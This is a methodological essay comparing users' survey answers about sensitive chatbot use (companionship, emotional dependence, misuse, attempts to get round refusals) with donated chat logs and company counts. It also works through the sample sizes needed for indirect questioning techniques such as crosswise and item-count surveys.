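For AI use, the chat log is the closest thing to a known true answer, because it records what each user typed. Researchers can get logs through data donation, in which users export and share their own chat history. AI companies can run automated checks on the logs of all their users. Several studies have compared logs with users' own answers, and the logs often show more sensitive use than users report. The two figures usually count different things, so the difference may not be underreporting, and none of the studies gives a reliable figure for how many users deny what they did.

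### Companionship on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. In the survey, 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, while 51.0% described their relationship with the chatbot they used most in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

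The first question made people choose one of four purposes: companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity. A man who uses the app mostly for fun, but sometimes to talk about his divorce, can truthfully choose entertainment. The descriptions could fit more than one purpose, and 41.4% of them did. The difference between the first figure and the last therefore doesn't show that nearly nine in ten companionship users denied using the app that way.

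The 11.8% and the 51.0% also come from the same people in the same survey. A respondent who wanted to hide a romantic relationship with a chatbot would be unlikely to go on to describe it in a text box. Conversely, the published shares imply that about 18% of those who chose companionship as their main purpose did not describe their chatbot in those terms, although they had already disclosed that use.

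The 92.9% counts anyone with a single companionship conversation, and donors shared about 20 sessions each on average. If 12% of a person's sessions were about companionship, the chance of finding at least one among 20 would be

1 − 0.88²⁰ = 0.92

So a figure like 92.9% could come from people who seek companionship only occasionally. The donated chats seem more intimate than that would suggest. Zhang and colleagues found emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic role-play in 68.0%. But role-play is an ambiguous sign on a site built for talking to characters. As they acknowledge, a romantic scene can be part of a story rather than an ongoing relationship, and a user who calls it entertainment may be right.

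The 92.9% doesn't fit with another finding they report, that 47.8% of people who had not chosen companionship as their main purpose had at least one companionship conversation. For both figures to be true of the donors, at least 86% of them, or about 205 people, must have chosen companionship. Only about 133 people in the whole survey did, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or describe something else.

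Donors also chose which conversations to share, in return for $20. Shy donors may have left out the most embarrassing ones, while others may have picked ones they thought would interest researchers. Zhang and colleagues warn of selective reporting, but the direction of the bias is unknown.

### What people don't notice about their own use

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct check by comparing each person's account with that person's own log. They wanted to know how often people hand personal judgements over to a chatbot. They defined four "oracle roles", in which the chatbot interprets a situation ("Does this text mean that she is upset?"), judges whether something is right, makes a decision, or writes a personal message. Each role has a counterpart that leaves the judgement to the user, such as listing several ways to read the text or editing a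 draft.

The 52 participants first ranked how often they had used AI in each of the eight roles. They then uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted about 141,000 messages into the roles or set them aside as irrelevant. Only 12 people had correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

The errors were more common for oracle roles than for other roles. When an oracle role was among the three most common in a person's log, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. A random ranking of eight roles would put any given one in the bottom three about 38% of the time, so people did no better than guessing on the oracle roles and much better on the rest. The result was the same when the researchers used only the last six months of each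 log, the period they had asked about.

The participants' reactions suggest that few were knowingly hiding anything, although shame could produce this pattern, since asking a chatbot what to think sounds worse than asking it for options. After seeing their results, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Someone who had lied about their use would have known what the log contained. Lying would also have achieved little, because the study was about to analyse their chats.

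Some participants were uncomfortable as well as surprised. One "felt a little gross" about how often they had asked AI what to do, and 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like. People who dislike a habit may avoid keeping count of it without meaning to deceive anyone, and more privacy wouldn't help them answer correctly.

Ordinary forgetting could also explain much of the gap. Random lapses would affect all eight roles equally, but some uses are easier to forget. Typing "Should I text him?" takes three seconds, so it is easier to forget than pasting in a draft and asking for changes. People's habits also change with their circumstances. One participant said that they let AI make decisions when they were under stress but preferred to work things out themselves when life was normal. If surveyed in a calm week, that person could honestly report working things out themselves and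 forget the times they let AI decide.

Finally, the categories were unfamiliar. The researchers described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", but a person who asks "Should I take this job?" may well consider that working it out themselves. Even two trained annotators agreed with Gemini on only 72% and 74% of test messages. In their written comments, 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis as accurate. The tool had shown them examples from their own chats, so their acceptance is some evidence of accuracy, but people readily accept plausible descriptions of themselves. Overall, the study is better evidence of poor self-knowledge than of concealment.

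People misjudge their AI use even when there is little to be ashamed of. In an experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no one said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out which day comes two days after Monday. When given the tasks, 54% used AI for the first and more than 21% for the second. These participants were predicting their behaviour instead of remembering it, but a person who can't predict such a habit may not notice it afterwards either.

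*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives an idea of how far surveys and logs differ on neutral topics. Voncken surveyed 93 people and compared the answers of 24 donors with 24 donated logs, without linking anyone's answers to their own log. The two sources agreed fairly well on how much people used ChatGPT. Daily activity and minutes per session were similar, and weekly use was only about 2.5 sessions higher in the survey answers.

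The logs and survey answers agreed much less on how people used it. Paragraph-length prompts were about 54 percentage points more common in the answers, while one-line prompts were about 42 points more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the answers. These gaps are imprecise because each group had only 24 people, but stigma probably doesn't explain the difference in prompt length, since hardly anyone is ashamed of typing a short prompt. Voncken concludes that surveys easily miss short exchanges. Many emotional questions to a chatbot are probably short, so surveys may miss those too.

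### Survey takers who get help from AI

People who take surveys for money have a more obvious reason to lie about using AI, since they could lose work if they admit it. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* uses a direct question, an item count and logs, though not for the same people. In July 2026, the researchers asked 504 workers on Prolific directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. They put the same statement in a double list for another 1,996 workers, which gave an estimate of 14.2%.

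The logs came from 408 other workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had donated their ChatGPT histories for an earlier study and now shared records of when they had started and finished each Prolific study. A language model read any ChatGPT messages sent between those times and judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. ChatGPT had done so at least once for 68.4% of the workers, but in only 1.00% of their 712,930 submissions.

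In an earlier survey of online research participants by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and A. J. Alvero, 34% admitted using AI to help with open-ended answers. The comparable figure from the log study is the 68.4% of workers who got AI help at least once, and by that measure the logs contain more AI use than people admit. Comparing the 34% with the 1% would wrongly suggest that people overreport their AI use, because the 34% is a share of people and the 1% is a share of submissions. The workers in the log study made about 1,750 submissions each on average, so someone who got help once counts fully towards the 68.4% and hardly at all towards the 1%. Assisted submissions were also concentrated among a few workers, with 5% of the workers making 64% of them.

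The size of the gap between chat logs and survey answers depends on who is in each sample. All the log donors used ChatGPT weekly, but only about 63% of the workers in the 2026 survey did. If those weekly users engaged in the stigmatized use at the donors' rate of 68.4%, and nobody else ever used AI, then about 43% of the survey sample had done it. Only 11.3% admitted it, which would mean about three quarters of those who had done it denied it.

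That would be a very high rate of denial, similar to that for tax evasion in Uganda, but fear probably explains only part of it. If fear were the main cause, the item count should have come much closer to 43%. The upper end of its margin of error is only 19%, and the difference between the two survey methods could easily be due to chance. This isn't conclusive, because item counts have missed many people whose records showed they had done what the survey asked about. But respondents had to get a practice example right before continuing, and the usual tests found no sign that the sensitive statement had changed their other answers.

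Forgetting seems at least as likely. The logs cover more than three years, and a worker may not remember asking ChatGPT to translate one sentence in 2023. Only 13.5% of the donors had help with at least 2% of their submissions, which is close to the shares who said yes in the survey. Perhaps people thought the survey was asking whether they did it regularly, not whether they had ever done it.

The 68.4% figure could also be too high or too low. One of the researchers checked 100 submissions during which the worker had used ChatGPT, and disagreed with the language model's classification of 12 of them. A single flagged submission is enough for a worker to be counted, so the chance of a mistaken count grows with the number of submissions. If the model wrongly flags 5% of the submissions during which a worker was chatting about something else, a worker with 20 such submissions has a 64% chance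 of being counted by mistake. On the other hand, the logs cover only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month, so some workers who were not counted may have had help from another service.

### How far feelings match the chats

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also linked survey answers to conversations. OpenAI offered a short survey to people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, then ran automated classifiers over their voice conversations. The classifiers were prompts that asked a language model whether, for example, the user was seeking support or expressing affection. OpenAI had both survey answers and usable conversations for about 400 heavy users.

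The classifiers generally flagged a larger share of conversations from users who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend." These users more often expressed affection, sought support and spoke of ChatGPT as if it had human qualities. Users' answers therefore matched their chats on average, but Phang and colleagues report only group averages, not how often individuals' answers matched their own chats. Their results can't show how many people rejected the word "friend" but still talked to ChatGPT as they would to a friend.

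Phang and colleagues ran the same classifiers on conversations from the four-week trial. Participants who said at the start that they were lonely showed more emotional cues in their chats, and those who reported more contact with other people showed fewer. The researchers saw no similar pattern for self-reported emotional dependence or problematic use, the two measures that matter most here.

Denial is one possible explanation, but there are others. The researchers gave many participants topics to discuss, which affected what they typed whether or not they were dependent. Few participants scored high on dependence, so there was little difference to find. Dependence may also be easier to see in how much people use AI than in what they type. The heaviest users did report more dependence by the end of the trial, and their messages also set off the classifiers more often.

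Chat logs can show little sign of strong feelings. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also completed a standard depression questionnaire. The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms talked about mental health in only 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1% for everyone else. Loneliness or isolation came up in 2.2% and 0.8% of the two groups' conversations, respectively.

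The researchers also tried to predict from language alone who had these symptoms. Given one person with symptoms and one without, their best model would correctly identify the person with symptoms 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About a quarter of the sample had these symptoms, compared with about a third of the people the model flagged.

A model that followed the conversation might do better, since this one relied on the kinds of words people used. The questionnaire also covered only the previous two weeks, while the chat histories could go back much further. Still, the problem is likely to be similar for dependence. Someone who can't get through an evening without a chatbot may spend the evening talking to it about films, and the content of that conversation may not show the dependence.

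### What the companies have counted

AI companies can count emotional use across all their users without a survey or donated chat logs. The estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The technology news site DIGIT reports that 0.03% of messages show such signs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated either figure. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a web page on how people use ChatGPT, covers messages up to September 2026. It sorts them by topic and by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something, but its text gives no share for emotional reliance.

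Anthropic has published two counts of personal conversations with its chatbot Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning personal exchanges that arise from emotional or psychological needs. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a sample from March and April 2026 to count conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives.

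| Chatbot and date | What the company counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Messages with such signs | 0.03% |
| Claude, June 2025 | Affective conversations | 2.9% |
| Claude, June 2025 | Conversations for companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Conversations asking for personal guidance | About 6% |
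| Claude, spring 2026 | Conversations asking for guidance on relationships | About 0.7% |

The later figure of 6% includes questions about personal finance and legal matters, which needn't be emotional, so the increase from 2.9% doesn't mean that emotional use of Claude doubled. Anthropic also filtered the later sample for unique users, so heavy users counted for less.

These shares are far below most survey figures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's 2.9% alongside national surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. The surveys count people and Anthropic counts conversations, so the gap does not by itself show that people greatly exaggerate their emotional use. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 27% of internet-using adults were companion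 users. If 27% of a chatbot's users had such conversations, and these made up a tenth of their chats, they would account for 2.7% of all conversations, so the figures could differ this much even if every respondent answered truthfully.

OpenAI's 0.15% counts people, but only within a single week. The share over a year is between 0.15%, if the same people show signs of attachment every week, and 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they are different people each week. That range is wide enough to include the 6.4% who told Verasight that they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection. The signs that OpenAI looked for may also be much stronger than a "connection", and outsiders can't rerun the count because they don't have the conversations.

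The figures also depend on the product. Romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1% of Claude conversations in 2025, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it. In the donated Character.AI sessions, romantic role-play was the norm. People who want an AI girlfriend will probably go to a service that offers one, so a count of Claude conversations won't include them.

The two studies also treat fiction differently. Anthropic removed stories and fictional dialogues before counting, and it kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages. A love scene between a user and an invented character could therefore count as companionship in the study by Zhang and colleagues but be missing from Anthropic's figures. Anthropic also did not follow individual users over time, which it says makes emotional dependency hard to study. A thousand affective conversations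 could come from a thousand people who each had one, or from ten people who talk to Claude every night.

### What a log leaves out

Most people who could donate their chats don't. About a fifth of the Character.AI users did, for an extra $20. Of the 139 people who qualified for the study by Cheng and colleagues, 52 finished it, even though the file contained none of their messages and they could inspect it before sharing it. The survey takers' ChatGPT histories came from 767 of 2,884 eligible people. The effort probably put off many of the others, since donors may have to install software or wait a day or more for their export. But people with embarrassing chats have another reason to refuse.

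Survey respondents can look more honest than they are if those who deny depending on a chatbot are less likely to donate their logs. In a hypothetical survey, 40 of 100 people who depend on a chatbot deny it. All 60 who admit it donate their logs, but only 10 of the 40 who deny it do. The researchers would then find 70 dependent people in the logs, 10 of whom had denied it, and estimate the denial rate at 14% instead of 40%.

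This objection applies less to the survey takers' chat histories than to most. The workers had donated them months earlier for an unrelated purpose, so they couldn't have removed chats with this study in mind. When the researchers later asked for the Prolific records, those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. That similarity is reassuring about the second request, but it doesn't show what was in the logs of the roughly 2,100 eligible people who never donated any.

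Donated logs can also be incomplete. An export can't include chats the user has already deleted, and people hiding a chatbot romance from a partner have a good reason to delete them. Others may keep such conversations in a second account or a different app. In these cases the log would seem to confirm the user's false denial, and researchers would record it as true. Although a chat in a log is fairly good evidence that the account's owner typed it, the absence of one is very weak evidence that the user's denial is true.

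Classifier errors can have the opposite effect and make honest people appear to be lying. Suppose that 1,000 people donate complete logs, that 50 of them depend on a chatbot, and that half of those 50 deny it. A classifier finds all 50 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950, or about 48 people, who truthfully say that they aren't dependent. Of the 98 people flagged, 73 denied being dependent, so the rate of denial appears to be 74% instead of 50%.

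People who checked samples of the automated labels in these studies agreed with 72% to 98% of them, depending on the study and task, so a 5% error rate is not an especially pessimistic assumption. As in surveys, such errors matter most when the behaviour is rare.

Researchers could catch some of these errors by showing users the flagged conversations and asking about them. Cheng and colleagues showed participants examples from their own chats, but only to explain the results. A user could say whether a love scene was part of a story, whether someone else had been using the account, or whether she had meant what she wrote. She might still lie, but she wouldn't have to remember three years of conversations.

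## Could a corrected survey measure dependence, misuse or jailbreaking?

Jailbreaking is the easiest of the three behaviours to measure with a corrected survey, because many people do it and chat logs record it. Emotional dependence is harder, because it is a matter of degree and some people hide it from themselves. A corrected survey probably can't measure serious misuse. Such misuse is so rare that the noise from any privacy technique would swamp it, and the worst offenders are unlikely to answer surveys.

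### How many people a survey would need

Suppose that 5% of people do something and researchers want a standard error of one percentage point, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. For a direct question, they divide π(1 − π) by the square of that error:

0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 people

For a crosswise question with a birthday share of p = 0.25, 72.5% of people would answer "the same", and the variance formula for that technique gives

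0.725 × 0.275 / (0.25 × 0.01²) = 7,975 people

In an item count, half of the sample sees each list. If the answers in each half have a variance of 1, the variance of the estimate is 1/(n/2) + 1/(n/2), or 4/n:

4 / 0.01² = 40,000 people

The counts of harmless statements in the real lists that Blair and colleagues reviewed had an average variance of 0.75, which would lower the required sample size to about 31,000. A double list would roughly halve that.

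At a prevalence of 0.5%, a standard error of one percentage point is too large to be useful, because the 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 2.5%. To keep the standard error at a fifth of the prevalence, researchers would need to reduce it to 0.1 points.

| Method | Prevalence 5%, standard error 1 point | Prevalence 0.5%, standard error 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 475 | about 5,000 |
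| Crosswise question, p = 0.25 | about 8,000 | about 755,000 |
| Item count, variance 1 | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

For the rarer behaviour, the direct question needs about ten times as many people, while the indirect techniques need about a hundred times as many because the noise from birthdays and harmless statements stays the same however rare the behaviour is. *The Optimal Sample Size in Crosswise Model for Sensitive Questions* (Jaworski, 2022) derives exact confidence intervals for the crosswise model and the sample needed for an interval of a given length. A survey firm could use these results instead of the approximations here.

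The crosswise model is more precise when fewer people have a birthday in the range used for its birthday question. According to *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, if a fifth of respondents answer at random, distinguishing a prevalence of 10% from zero takes about 1,400 people when that share, p, is 0.3, but only about 400 when it is 0.1. The smaller share also gives respondents less privacy.

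A noisy technique is worth using if it removes a large enough bias. Blair and colleagues calculated how biased a direct question must be before an item count is typically more accurate. With the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, the threshold is 5.6 points for 1,000 people and 3.9 points for 2,000. Where researchers expected underreporting, the average gap between the two methods was only 3.5 points. So in surveys of those sizes, an item count would typically be less accurate than a direct question, even if everyone answered the item count honestly.

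If 5% of people engage in a behaviour and half of them deny it, a direct question underestimates the rate by 2.5 percentage points. By the same formulas, an item count becomes more accurate than a direct question at about 5,000 people. If only 0.5% engage in the behaviour, the bias can't exceed half a point, and even if nine in ten of them denied it, an item count would need about 150,000 people to be more accurate.

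### Turning dependence into one question

The basic indirect techniques estimate the share of people who would truthfully say yes to one question, but researchers usually measure dependence with several statements. Researchers could put each statement into a separate crosswise question, but the results would be hard to interpret because they wouldn't show whether the same people agreed with several statements. If 5% agree with each of five statements, the same 5% might agree with all five, or 25% might each agree with one. People who agree with all five are probably in serious trouble, while those who agree with only one might not be.

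A single question about dependence should describe an event, such as "In the past month, have you called off plans with other people so that you could talk to a chatbot?" This is less open to interpretation than the word "dependent", which most of the young users in Milton and colleagues' study associated with schoolwork and saving effort. But people with no friends have no plans to call off, so the question would miss some of the loneliest users. "Have you tried to spend less time talking to a chatbot, and failed?" would catch some of them, but not those who have never tried. Researchers should first ask such questions directly alongside a full dependence scale, to learn how many high scorers say yes.

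Privacy can't make answers accurate when people hide their dependence from themselves. Asking them about a specific event may work a little better than asking about dependence, because it's easier to reject a label than to forget missing a friend's birthday dinner.

### Techniques for amounts and scales

Survey researchers have extended the indirect techniques beyond yes-or-no questions. In an item sum, respondents add up amounts instead of counting statements. *Item Sum Double-List Technique* (Krumpal, Jann and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that asked one group for their monthly housing costs and another for the sum of their housing costs and earnings from undeclared work. The difference between the two averages estimates the average undeclared earnings.

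A survey firm could ask one group how many minutes they spent watching television yesterday, and ask another group for the total minutes they spent watching television and talking to an AI companion. If the averages are 90 and 97, the estimated average time with a companion is seven minutes a day. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 80 minutes, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 14 minutes. Krumpal and colleagues made the technique more efficient by giving everyone two lists, but they still assigned about four fifths of their 6,546 Dutch respondents to it and a fifth to direct questions.

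The average also doesn't show how many people have a problem. An average of seven minutes a day could come from 5% of people spending 140 minutes with a companion, or from 70% spending ten minutes.

*The Poisson Extension of the Unrelated Question Model* (Iberl, Aljovic and colleagues, 2024) uses yes-or-no questions about a fixed period to estimate how often people do something. It combines them with a form of randomized response in which a chance device sends some respondents to a harmless question instead. The share who say yes grows with the length of the period, at a speed that depends on how often the behavior occurs. If 3.9% of people had tried to get round a refusal in the past week and 8.6% in the past four weeks, that would fit 10% of people trying about once a fortnight. The calculation assumes that attempts come at random and at a steady rate, which isn't true of someone who spends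 one weekend testing a new chatbot and then loses interest.

Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, propose one procedure for both yes-or-no answers and amounts, and argue that it would work well on a computer. *Reducing Social Desirability Bias Via Item Randomized Response* comes closest to what a dependence scale needs. It presents a model for rating scales that hides a respondent's answer to each statement but still lets researchers estimate that person's overall score. Wlömert, Pellenwessel and colleagues (2018), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Social Desirability Bias*, extend the approach to several scales at once and apply it to academic misconduct. They note that some statements are more sensitive than others, which is surely true of dependence as well, since nightly use is easier to admit than "an unbearable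 emptiness" when the chatbot becomes distant.

But estimating each person's score reduces privacy, because the technique hides individual answers better than it hides the overall score. A user might not mind if a company saw her scrambled answer to one statement, but she would probably mind if it could work out from twenty such answers that she was dependent.

### Misuse and the people who don't answer

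Privacy techniques are best suited to behaviour that people hide for fear of punishment, so they might work for fairly common minor fraud, such as using a chatbot to fake a receipt for an expense claim. If 5% of employees had done this, a crosswise survey of 8,000 could estimate the share to within about two percentage points, provided few people answered carelessly.

The misuse that worries safety researchers most is much rarer. Suppose one person in 10,000 has used a chatbot to plan a serious crime. In a crosswise survey of a million people, the standard error would be 0.087 percentage points, nearly nine times the true prevalence of 0.01%. A direct survey of the same size would reach about 100 offenders if they were as willing to take part as everyone else. They are very unlikely to be, since someone who runs a scam operation has little reason to fill in questionnaires for a pound or two.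 If offenders were a tenth as likely to respond, even a technique that made every respondent honest would find only about ten of them.

The share of people who misuse AI is also a poor guide to the harm, because a fraudster who sends 50,000 messages counts the same as a teenager who sends one. A regulator would learn more about serious misuse from records of victims and of accounts that companies have closed, although these records omit undetected misuse.

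### When people boast about jailbreaking

About a quarter of regular chatbot users told Grosse and Ebert that they had tried to get round a refusal, and they gave mild motives. The noise from an indirect questioning technique is tolerable at that prevalence, but people may feel too little shame about these attempts for the technique to correct much underreporting. Some may even claim attempts they never made.

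Blair and colleagues point out that people have reason to hide racist views in some circles and to flaunt them in others. Jailbreaking may be similar. A computer science student might try to impress people by exaggerating her attempts, while an employee using a company account might deny his. Even if the boasts and denials roughly cancelled out in the total, as the errors did in one of Höglinger and Jann's dice games, a comparison between students and employees would still be wrong.

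Privacy should discourage boasting, because a boast is pointless if nobody can see it. An indirect technique could therefore give a lower figure than a direct question and still be more accurate. Krumpal and colleagues expected men to exaggerate their number of sexual partners when asked directly and women to understate theirs, so their technique should have lowered the men's average and raised the women's. Anyone testing an indirect technique on jailbreaking should likewise predict in advance whether it will raise or lower each group's figure, instead of treating a higher figure as a success. In *Quantifying Under- and Over-reporting In Surveys Through a Dual Questioning-Technique Design*, de Jong, Fox and Steenkamp offer a statistical model for surveys in which some people underreport and others overreport.

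### Correcting a survey from a checked subsample

Researchers could also keep the direct question and correct its errors afterwards. They would check some respondents' answers against chat logs, calculate the false-negative rate f and the false-positive rate g, and apply them to the whole survey. If the survey gives 3.45%, half of doers deny the behaviour and 1% of everyone else is wrongly counted, then

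π = (observed − g) / (1 − f − g) = (0.0345 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.01) = 0.05

The correction recovers the true 5% only because f and g are exactly right. A random subsample of 300 people would include about 15 doers, so the 95% interval for f would run from roughly 25% to 75%. The estimate of g would depend on about three people and could easily be off by a percentage point. The table shows how such errors affect the corrected estimate.

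| | g = 0% | g = 1% | g = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 30% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| f = 50% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| f = 70% | 11.5% | 8.4% | 5.2% |

A one-point error in g changes the result about as much as a 20-point error in f, because nearly everyone in the sample has never engaged in the behaviour. Researchers studying rare behaviour therefore need to measure g as carefully as f, though those who worry about shame naturally concentrate on f.

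Relying on volunteers adds a bias that a larger subsample doesn't fix. Suppose that, among people who engage in the behaviour, those who admit it are three times as likely to share their logs as those who deny it. Only a quarter of the volunteers from this group will have denied it, so researchers will set f at 25%. The corrected estimate is then 0.0245 / 0.74, or 3.3%, which is lower than the uncorrected one.

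They can avoid part of this bias by checking the yes and no answers separately, since they know how everyone answered, including people who kept their logs private. In this example, 72.5% of the yes answers are true and 2.6% of the no answers are false. If the volunteers' logs reveal those two rates, then

π = 0.0345 × 0.725 + 0.9655 × 0.026 = 0.05

This works even if people who said yes volunteer far more often than people who said no. About 1,000 logs from people who said no would be enough to estimate the 2.6% to within one percentage point. The method still fails if people who falsely said no are less likely to volunteer than people who truthfully said no. If they are half as likely to share their logs, the corrected survey estimate falls to 3.8%, which is closer to the truth than the survey's own figure but still too low.

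### False trends and false differences

Companies and regulators often care more about whether prevalence is rising than about its exact level. Suppose that 10% of people depend on a chatbot in both of two years, but the share who admit it rises from 50% to 70% as AI companions become more accepted. The survey would show a rise from 5% to 7%. With 2,000 respondents each year, this false increase would be statistically significant, and a larger sample would make it look more certain.

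The same problem can reverse a ranking of products. If 8% of one companion app's users are dependent and 80% of them admit it, while 12% of another's are dependent but only 40% admit it, the survey gives 6.4% for the first app and 4.8% for the second. The second app looks safer even though a larger share of its users are dependent. A company could also improve its score by making users ashamed of their dependence, since fewer would admit it.

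Differences between groups are no more reliable. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 32% of men (168 of 520) and 16% of women (60 of 380) said they had tried to get round a refusal. If men and women had tried equally often and nobody exaggerated, women who had tried would have to be half as likely as men to admit it. That seems too large a difference for such a mildly worded question, so part of the gap is probably real, but boasting by men could account for some of it.

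Even small differences in reporting can matter in a trial. Fang and colleagues found that participants who talked to ChatGPT through an engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on the five-point dependence scale than those who typed, after adjusting for time spent. If just over half of the voice group had rated one of the scale's five statements one point too low, that would explain the whole difference. Nothing suggests that they did, though people might find it more embarrassing to admit depending on something that sounds human. But recorded usage, which doesn't rely on self-report, was higher in the engaging voice group, at about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text.

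Indirect techniques are rarely precise enough to settle such questions. Blair and colleagues calculate that an item count with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 points. The crosswise model has an advantage in measuring change, because false positives from random answers cancel out when researchers subtract one year's estimate from another's, as long as the share of random answers stays the same. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would still take about 33,000 people a year.

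Bursztyn and colleagues describe simpler safeguards for trials. Researchers can contact participants again later with a seemingly unrelated survey, so that participants no longer take a chatbot's warning about dependence as a cue to the expected answer. They can also ask people which answers they think others would approve of. If perceived disapproval differs between the arms of a trial, or falls over the years while reported dependence rises, the reported difference or trend is suspect.

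A more thorough check is to investigate some participants in person. *Measuring the measurement error* describes a field experiment in which people received cash, therapy, both or neither. According to the survey answers, both treatments reduced crime and other sensitive behaviours. Local researchers then spent several days with a random subsample, building trust before asking again about four of the behaviours and two kinds of spending. They found that people underreported their spending but showed little underreporting of most of the sensitive behaviours, and they found no link between underreporting of those behaviours and the treatments. A trial of a companion app could do the same with a few dozen participants, chosen at random to avoid relying only on volunteers.

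### One study that combines the methods

Van den Hout, Böckenholt and van der Heijden (2010) combined direct and indirect questions in *Estimating the prevalence of sensitive behaviour and cheating with a dual design*. A study of AI use could add to this design a check for careless answers and, with consent, respondents' chat logs. Jailbreaking would be a good first subject because it is common and logs show it clearly.

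An outside survey firm could recruit 12,000 weekly chatbot users and ask whether, in the past three months, they had tried to make a chatbot do something it had refused. A random 4,000 would answer directly, and the other 8,000 would answer a crosswise question. The crosswise group would also get a second crosswise question about something almost nobody has done, such as appearing in court over a text a chatbot wrote for them. The firm would invite everyone to share their logs for those three months only after they had answered, because people who knew about the check in advance might answer more honestly than they would in an ordinary survey.

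*A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* recommends matching the two crosswise questions in appearance, topic and sensitivity, and randomising the order of the questions and answer options, so that people pay equal attention to both. Checking for inattention matters because, in the paper's reanalysis of published crosswise studies, many results differed significantly from those of direct questions only if fewer than 20% of respondents had answered at random.

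Suppose 25% of respondents say yes to the direct question, the crosswise estimate is 32%, and the estimate for the near-zero item is 6%. That 6% implies that 12% of respondents answered at random, so the corrected crosswise estimate is (0.32 − 0.06) / 0.88, or 29.5%. This is still 4.5 points above the direct figure. The margin of error on that gap is about three points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

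The logs provide a separate estimate. If they confirm 95% of the yes answers in the direct group and show attempts by 6% of those who said no, the total is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.06, or 28%. That is close to the corrected crosswise figure, which suggests that most of the users missed by the direct question were hiding their attempts, because forgetting would lower both the direct and crosswise figures but not the logged total.

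Other results would point to other explanations:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three estimates agree | People report their attempts fairly honestly |
| The crosswise estimate is higher, but the correction removes the gap | Careless answers caused the gap |
| The two survey estimates agree, but the logs show many more attempts | People forgot, understood the question differently or didn't trust the privacy technique |
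| The corrected crosswise estimate is higher, but the logs of those who said no show few attempts | Those hiding attempts kept or deleted their logs, or the correction missed some false positives |
| The corrected crosswise estimate is lower, and the logs don't support many of the yes answers | Some people boasted |

Researchers could also use the crosswise group's logs to test the technique itself. If the logs clearly showed that 300 people had tried to get round a refusal, the crosswise estimate for those 300 should be close to 100%, with a margin of error of about ten points. A result of 70% would show that the technique still missed many people who had tried this, at least among those willing to share their logs.

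The same design could cover one sign of dependence. Researchers might instead ask whether people had talked to a chatbot for more than three hours in a single day, and compare the answers with the message times in their chat logs. The design would work much less well for fraud, since people who shared their logs could be handing over evidence of a crime.
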